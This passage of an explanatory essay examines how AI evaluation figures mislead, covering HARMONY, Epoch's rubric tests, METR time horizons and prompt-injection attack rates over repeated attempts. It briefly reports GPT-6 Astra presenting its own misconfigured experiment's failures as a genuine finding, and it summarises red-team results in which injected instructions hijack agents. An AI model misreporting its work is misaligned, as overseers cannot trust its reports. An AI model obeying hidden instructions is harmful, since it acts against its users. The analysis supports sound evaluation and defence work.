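Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied HARMONY to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families, all much weaker than today's best. HARMONY varied a lot between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, to see whether the average depended on having too many of one kind. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions with high HARMONY, but it often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with low HARMONY. They concluded that low-HARMONY benchmarks are more likely to have averages that overstate a model's broad competence.

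The PubMedQA result is a good reason to be cautious about a medical average, but part of the contrast may come from the method. The rule removed up to half the questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY and as few as one in twenty from those with high HARMONY, and a score is more likely to change when more of the test is removed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues examined the effect of the removal rate separately. A change in the score shows only that the average depended on the mix of questions, and the original score overstated the model's competence only if the score fell after the questions were removed.

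In their results for OLMo 2, a family of open models with versions released from different stages of training, HARMONY fell at first and then rose steadily as training continued, while average accuracy changed only slightly. If HARMONY is a good measure of evenness, the models became more even during that rise, and someone watching only the average would have missed it. Larger models were less even in the Qwen and Llama families but more even in Gemma and OLMo, so size was a poor guide to evenness.

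Whether HARMONY is a good measure of evenness is less clear. The formula gives strange answers in some simple invented cases:

| Groups in the benchmark | Accuracy in each group | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| Four of equal size | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 1.00 |
| Four of equal size | 100%, 100%, 20%, 20% | 1.00 |
| Two, with 60% and 40% of the questions | 100%, 0% | 0.90 |
| Four, with 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the questions | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.42 |

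A model that is perfect on half the benchmark and very bad on the rest gets the same HARMONY as one that is equally good at everything, because all four of its groups are 40 points from its average and so get the same closeness. Fixed would get 0.90 if the clustering program separated the tasks Fixed solves from the ones it doesn't. But a model whose average matches its score in every group gets 0.42 if most of the questions belong to one group.

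Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that HARMONY isn't meant to measure how large the gaps are, and that it should accompany results for each group, not replace them. They also found that HARMONY values based on their automatic grouping closely matched values based on known groups. This supports the grouping, but it can't show that the formula measures what a reader cares about. Most readers would find a list of accuracies by group more useful, because figures like 100% and 20% are easy to understand.

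### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch has also tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and analysing data. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the work against a rubric, a list of what they would expect from a human colleague. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

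Despite that 65%, Hong and colleagues wrote that every one of the tasks "would be rejected or revised if a human had submitted it". If they had marked each task as a pass or a fail, as the Remote Labor Index does, the same work would have scored 0%. A minister who read "65% on real office work" would probably think the system could take over about two thirds of the tasks, when it could take over none.

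Rubric items also differ in importance, and an average that counts them equally hides this. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experiment like that could be worthless even if it met most of its rubric items.

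The average also depends on which tasks stay in the test. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task was sensible, but the 65% therefore describes only work that AI can't yet do. Gould faced a similar reference-class problem, but here the class changes as the systems improve.

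In November Epoch tested six models again, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. But Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

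Hong and colleagues' October article suggests why a model's index score might not match its performance in an office. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In the October test, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. Two models with the same benchmark score could therefore differ widely on tasks the benchmarks leave out.

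Luck can also separate two models on a test as small as October's, because a few unusual results among 11 tasks can move an average a long way. Readers therefore need to know the spread between tasks even to judge how far to trust the average. Suppose one model beat another by 15 points on average. If the gap between them typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the average gap would have a typical error of about 6 points, and a 15-point lead would be hard to attribute to chance. If it varied by 40 points, the error would be about 12, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

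### When the average is the right figure

One advantage of an average is that it is more stable than the separate scores it replaces. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used a test with 206 tasks in 11 domains, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. If the tasks were spread evenly, each domain would have about 19. With pass-or-fail marking, a score of 60% on 19 tasks has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, while the same score on all 206 has a margin of about 7. Readers given 11 domain scores instead of one average learn more about the spread, but much of the variation they see may be noise.

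Averages also make comparison easier. The news site ProPakistani explains that Epoch designed its index to compare models over long periods, especially once the best models score near the maximum on individual benchmarks. No single benchmark could do that. A published average is also harder to cherry-pick than a long list of results, from which a company's press office or a critic can quote only the results that suit them.

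This protection is only partial, because somebody has to choose what goes into the average. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, and concentrated on fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. This is reasonable for tracking those models, but a minister who wants to know whether AI can help run a government department should give their overall ranking little weight.

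The strongest case for the mean is that it gives the right total. Ten patients like those in the first invented group of cancer patients live for 352 months in total, so a hospital planning their care needs the mean of 35.2 months. Multiplying the median of 8 by ten would give only 80 months. Similarly, a company that gives an AI system 10,000 varied tasks a month, like those in the test, can expect about 6,000 successes from either Fixed or Variable. If each success is worth the same and each failure does the same harm, the company has no reason to care how the failures are distributed.

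Those conditions are strict. A company that gave the systems one task 10,000 times would still get about 6,000 successes from Variable, but either 10,000 or none from Fixed. If one kind of failure, such as deleting the company's customer records, could cost more than all the successes are worth, the company would need to know how often that failure happens, however good the average is.

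## The 50% time horizon

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the system is as likely to fail as to succeed. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. A pass rate gives a two-minute task the same weight as a ten-hour one, whereas the time horizon takes task length into account. Of the usual AI figures, it is the closest to Gould's eight months, since both are lengths of time taken from the halfway point of a curve.

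### From timed tasks to a curve

METR based the time horizons it published up to May 2026 on at most 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take up to 30 hours. A program can check the result of each task.

METR first times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times by multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. This gives slow attempts less weight than the ordinary mean does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary mean is 2.5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that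 METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

Next, the AI system tries each task on its own, usually six to eight times. The marking program records a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for passes that the system got by cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the predicted chance that the system passes it. METR chooses h and β separately for each system, so that the curve matches its passes and fails as closely as possible. The formula is easier to follow when rearranged:

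p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For a task whose length is exactly h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of β. So h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and it can make a big difference. Suppose two systems, Steep and Shallow, both have a horizon of two hours, but β is 2 for Steep and 0.5 for Shallow:

| Human time for the task | Steep's chance of passing | Shallow's chance of passing |
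|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 41% |
| 16 hours | 2% | 26% |

Steep is the better choice for someone with many half-hour jobs, and Shallow for someone who would value an occasional success on a two-day job. A report that gave only the two-hour time horizon would make Steep and Shallow look the same, just as the eight-month median did for the two invented groups of patients.

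METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. It equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is one hour for Steep and seven and a half minutes for Shallow. The two horizons together determine the whole fitted curve.

The horizon is a median in a slightly unusual sense. METR's curve is like a survival curve, but it shows the chance of success at each task length instead of the share of patients still alive at each time. If we treat the task lengths at which a system would fail as survival times, h is their median. METR infers the curve from the system's results on separate tasks, rather than watching it work through an ever longer task until it fails, so h is not the middle value of anything METR recorded.

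A mean would not be useful here. When β is 1 or less, the curve falls so slowly on the right that its mean is infinite. METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8.

### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need for a task, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty. Many people mistakenly take it to mean that an AI system can work alone for two hours, and METR addresses this first in its frequently asked questions. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

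Hours from separate jobs don't add up to a longer task. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

A two-hour horizon could mean that a system can do half of all two-hour tasks or that it has an even chance on each. METR says the answer is somewhere in between. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest.

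This puts GPT-5 between Fixed, the invented system that always solves the same tasks, and Variable, whose results depend on luck. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each task in the last third, differences between tasks would account for about two thirds of the spread in its results, and differences between runs of the same task would account for the rest. Other systems show a similar pattern. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all fails. The actual share was 83%. So a user whose system fails a task near its horizon will often see it fail again, however many times they retry.

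Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a January 2026 note for METR called *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A system with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on those tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

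For some kinds of work there may be no useful horizon. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance software job and whether a model could do it, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Kwa still doesn't know why. If success doesn't depend on a task's length, the fitted curve is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% means very little.

Even within software, an employee who already knew the project would often finish one of METR's two-hour tasks faster, because the people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer or a new hire. The tasks were also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the overall quality of their work instead of relying on automatic checks.

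An employer also can't safely hand over every task that is shorter than the horizon. Steep would fail one in five one-hour tasks. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Doubling a horizon doesn't double the work a company can automate either, because the remaining failures may take people longer to sort out.

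Finally, the figure is much less precise than it looks. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its own tasks and runs, with some appearing twice and others not at all, and fitting the curve again each time. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He added that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, although comparisons between models are a bit more reliable than the separate intervals suggest.

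The interval runs from about 2 to 20 hours because METR has too few tasks to locate the 50% point of the curve precisely. It doesn't mean that the length of task Opus 4.5 can manage varies that much from day to day.

### Ord's half-life model

Since most published horizons use the 50% level, a reader who needs a more reliable system has to guess how much shorter its tasks must be. Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed a simple rule in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that a system has the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. The horizon is then a half-life, and success follows the formula that the Sydney oncologists' multiples roughly match:

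p = 2^(−t/h)

Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and the system has to get all of them right. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. If the system has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

By the same arithmetic as for patients, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of it. If the rule were right, a system with a two-hour 50% horizon could reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take people less than two minutes.

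METR's estimates of 80% horizons allow a rough check. Ord gives the 50% and 80% horizons for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes GPT-5's from METR's report. The 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 can be calculated from percentages that METR published in March 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if risk is constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
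| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |

Ord thought that the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the margin of error, which was reasonable. The gaps for the two later models are larger and in the same direction. If METR's curve is right, GPT-5 is less reliable on short tasks than the half-life rule implies, and more likely to succeed on long ones. It would pass 80% of 25-minute tasks, compared with 88% under constant risk, and about 23% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 5%.

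Part of the gap comes from METR's statistics. METR reads both horizons off one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Until March 2026, METR's fitting method also contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 date from before the correction, but those for Opus 4.6 date from after it and have the widest gap of the three.

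### Evidence that the risk falls

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a curve in which the risk of failure can rise or fall as a task goes on. It can be written as

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model, in which the risk is constant. When k is below 1, the risk falls over time. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that is 21 minutes, which is much closer to METR's 25 minutes than the 44 minutes predicted by constant risk. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is 9 minutes against METR's 15, a slightly worse match than the half-life rule gives.

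The risk of failure could fall during a task because the systems settle into their work, or it could appear to fall because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if the risk is constant within each task, the hard tasks would produce most of the early failures and the easy ones would keep the curve up at longer lengths, just as a mixed group of patients can produce many early deaths and a long tail of survivors. Ord had made this point about the people METR timed, whose success also fell more slowly than constant risk predicts. It seems to apply even more strongly to GPT-5, which always solved some tasks and never solved others of similar length. METR's data record whether each run passed but not where it went wrong, so they can't separate the two explanations.

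The data don't show which curve to use. Hamilton found that METR's curve fit only slightly better than his own. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports a similar result on mathematical programming problems, where the half-life model and METR's curve gave much the same rankings and horizons of similar size.

The curves agree in the middle, where there are plenty of results, and differ at the ends. For GPT-5's 99% horizon, the half-life model gives about two minutes, METR's curve gives 29 seconds, and Hamilton's, with k at 0.6, gives seven seconds. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't publish them because it has too few tasks to measure them.

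### How much the analysis changes the answer

METR's own staff have done some of the most useful work on possible errors in its figures. In a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry described how correcting the fitting method had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. He then tried about a dozen other reasonable curves. For Opus 4.6, the results differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level.

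In one of these checks, Barry altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. On METR's curve, very short tasks are almost certain passes, so a few careless failures on them make the whole curve shallower. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end, a shallower curve crosses 50% later, so Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks added to its measured horizon.

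The horizon also depends on which tasks are included. Without the minority of tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' changed by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

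*How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted in December 2025, had already pointed out that only 14 of the tasks were between one and four hours long. It also noted that METR had published descriptions of the larger collection that most of its tasks came from. A developer could therefore train its models on similar tasks and raise their horizons without making them better at much else. That doesn't prove that any developer did so, but nobody could rule it out from the horizon alone.

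The human times are another source of error. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR's overestimates are probably largest for the tasks it lists as longest, which would make the best models' horizons too long. Barry's rough correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though he warned against relying on those numbers.

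A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed. If someone gives up after five hours, the task would have taken that person more than five hours, so leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. Counting these attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR ignored them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. The best treatment is probably somewhere in between, since some of those people did run out of ability or patience.

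| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Private tasks only | Down 40% for Opus 4.6; 5–10% either way for most others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models |
| Correcting for errors in human times | Down perhaps 25–40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Counting failed human attempts | Up 28–47% |

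If we crudely apply the last two corrections together, Opus 4.6's horizon is between about 9 and 13 hours, close to METR's 12. That is partly luck, but Barry also found that reasonable choices generally gave results within METR's confidence intervals. Similarly, when METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures were within the old intervals. This is reassuring about METR's honesty but less so about the precision of its estimates, because the intervals are very wide.

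Nguyen and Fithian asked instead whether an extra hour always means the same thing. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of that relationship from data on 26 AI systems, and their model predicted success better on tasks they had held back.

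The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave almost the same curves. But the line could have other flat stretches at longer task lengths, which METR's formula would not reveal. A system could double its horizon across such a stretch while improving only slightly.

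### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

By May 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models' abilities. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph that month and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also said that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

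The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of about four months for the horizons on METR's graph, compared with seven months in the 2025 paper.

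Progress is less impressive where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago models were "clearly below" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, because the quality of an answer can't be checked automatically.

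The day after the update, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the graph badly misleads people about real work. OpenAI and Google had published data on how their own staff use AI. Naam compared the 80% horizons in those data with those expected for the same models on METR's scale. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

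A minister who had heard "26.7 hours" and then learned "12 minutes" would feel cheated. But the 26.7 hours is Naam's conversion of scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons, not a METR measurement, and it is well above the 16 hours that METR considered reliable on its old tasks. One objection Naam lists is that Epoch's index may be the wrong starting point. It seems strong against the 133-fold gap but weaker against the general finding, because OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

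Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI about its internal use, so this could be true. But it can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that comparison uses the same models on both sides.

Some of the tasks that employees give an AI system may be impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea was never going to work. Even a few impossible tasks would have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is normally a quarter of h. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the system needs to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon halves to an eighth of h. If 15% are impossible, it falls to a sixteenth. If 20% are impossible, the system can't reach 80% at any task length, however capable it is. Impossible tasks could therefore account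 for a good part of Naam's gap, but we can't tell how much without knowing how common they are. They would not make the internal figures wrong, because employers face impossible tasks too and would want to know how often the work comes back unfinished.

METR had also warned that its tasks were cleaner than real work and that horizons would range over several orders of magnitude across the economy. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason not to treat a METR horizon as a forecast for an office, but they don't show that METR misjudged its own tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people post the graph implying that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's method doesn't support that inference by itself.

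METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. Kwa wrote that the important numbers were the doubling time and the date at which horizons would reach a month of work, or 167 hours. If every horizon on the graph were three times too long, the doubling time would be the same. An error in only the latest model's figure has a limited effect on that date. Growing from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, which is 15 months if each takes four months and 27 months if each takes seven. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 40% lower, the date would be only about three months later at the faster rate.

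Most of the evidence supports this defence. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the horizons changed a lot. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, and their estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's graph.

The defence fails if the errors grow with the length of the task. METR has few human timings for its longest tasks, so a consistent mistake in the estimates would distort the trend as models become able to do them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look too short and progress too slow. Naam's figures suggest that METR's trend instead overstates progress on real work. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would lag METR's tasks by about 20 months at a doubling time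 of four months, which might not matter to someone planning for 2030. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. Four months at one company is too short to establish a different trend, but if the gap keeps widening, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to when AI can do that company's work.

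## Repeated attempts and rare failures

The 50% time horizon describes the middle of a curve, but many of the AI failures that worry governments lie in the tail. A failure that is rare in any one use can still happen often. An attacker can keep trying, perhaps hundreds of times, and one-in-a-million cases will occur every day in a system with hundreds of millions of users.

### An attacker who tries again

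The best published figures on repeated attempts concern prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system may follow it instead of its user. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had the security firm Gray Swan test the model with attacks that had already worked on several other models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%. The Decoder doesn't say whether it used the card's chart for hidden instructions alone or the one that also includes direct attacks on the model.

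Success within k attempts is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 4.7%, the formula overshoots the reported figures, slightly at ten attempts and hugely at a hundred:

| Attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
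|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The shortfall arises because some scenarios resist attack far better than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The success rate would then be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred, almost exactly what The Decoder reports. After a few dozen attempts, attacks have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, so further attempts add very little. Some of the shortfall could also come from attacks that resemble each other, since a model that resists one will probably resist its near copies.

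Real scenarios are unlikely to split this neatly, and other splits also fit the figures. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success in the resistant 37% of scenarios, the three percentages would hardly change, but 10,000 attempts would succeed at least once in 86% of scenarios instead of 63%. The series therefore shows variation between scenarios that a single rate can't, but it is little help in predicting how often attackers would succeed if they made many more attempts than the testers did.

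Another test in the same card shows the spread more directly. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, refines its attacks over repeated attempts, and it had up to 200 attempts per scenario to hijack models operating a computer. Against Opus 4.5 in its standard mode, 0.71% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios. All the 200-attempt percentages in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 scenarios and 2,800 attempts. If so, about 20 attempts succeeded, all in four scenarios. If 20 successes had been scattered at random, about 11 scenarios would have had at least one.

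A single-attempt rate can also make a defence look better than it is. When Anthropic added its safeguards to an older model, Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting), attackers' single-attempt success rate fell from 14.2% to 9.1%, but their success rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. That rise is probably just one more scenario out of 14, so it doesn't show that the safeguards did harm, but they didn't stop a persistent attacker. The safeguards did somewhat better for Opus 4.6, for which VentureBeat reports a 200-attempt rate of 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. In that test, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards.

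The relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker. If an attacker can try again after every failure, the company running the system should look at the figure for a hundred attempts or more. An attacker who plants an instruction on a public web page gets one try at each of the many AI systems that visit it. At a 4.7% success rate, 10,000 visits would give 470 successes on average. But all the visitors read the same text, so the real number could easily be close to zero or in the thousands.

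The 4.7% also comes from unusually strong attacks, because Gray Swan picked ones that had worked on several models. A randomly chosen malicious web page would probably succeed less often. Anthropic warns that test results can also understate the risk, since a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still fail against new ones.

### What developers reported in 2026

The newer models have much lower rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for hidden instructions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection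 test it reported. But of the models tested as coding and computer-use agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often, so a low injection rate does not rule out misuse by the system's own user.

The attack success rates of 63% and 2% aren't directly comparable, because the first allows a hundred attempts and the second only 15, and they come from different Gray Swan tests. On the invented 63–37 split, Opus 4.5 would have been at about 43% after 15 attempts, so there was very likely a large improvement, but these two figures aren't enough to work out its size.

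The 2.0% is also reported for only one number of attempts. Perhaps the first attempt succeeds in 2% of scenarios and no attempt ever succeeds in the rest, in which case the success rate after a hundred attempts would still be 2%. Or perhaps every attempt in every scenario has a 0.13% chance of success, in which case at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 13% of the time. A second figure, for one attempt or for a hundred, would help readers tell these possibilities apart.

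Other developers have published less. When VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures in spring 2026, it found that no two matched:

| Developer | Main prompt-injection figures | Numbers of attempts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | Attack success in four kinds of use | 1, 10 and 100 in one test; 1 and 200 in two others |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Robustness score of 0.963 in one kind of use | One score |
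| Google (Gemini 3) | None | None |
| Meta | Attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% by its protective software, on 97 public tasks | One score for each set-up |

OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that fail, so a higher number is better. The score fell from 0.998 for the previous model, GPT-5.4, to 0.963. The share of successful attacks therefore rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about 18 times as high, though the fall in the score looks small. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI didn't present this as a step backwards. OpenAI tested against attacks it already knew about, while Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model they were attacking.

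OpenAI has since reported results for direct and hidden attacks separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for hidden attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content. For a later model, GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives scores of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against hidden ones. The failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so hidden attacks worked 287 times as often, although the scores sound similar. If 2.87% is the rate for single attempts, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds could range from 2.87%, if attacks always work in the same scenarios and never in others, to 95%, if the attempts are independent.

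Anthropic's reporting is fuller, but readers can still pick the wrong figure from it. In tests with a web browser, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products. VentureBeat warns that a company building its own product on the bare model doesn't get those safeguards, so it should start from a figure closer to 31.5%. A minister who compared Anthropic's 31.5% with OpenAI's 0.963, or with Google, which gave no figure, might well conclude that Anthropic had the least safe model, even though it had disclosed the most.

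### When a test finds no failures

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with its safeguards on. The Decoder's headline suggested that the problem might be solved. How much can zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios prove?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

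(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% after 200 trials without a failure, which would mean 15,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. But most readers of a briefing would assume that "no failures in 200 tests" means a rate near zero, although the result is also compatible with 15,000 failures in a million uses.

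For the 129 browser scenarios, the bound is 2.3%, or one scenario in 43. That is a good result, especially since attacks on Opus 5 without the safeguards succeeded 3.7% of the time, but it falls short of showing that the problem is solved.

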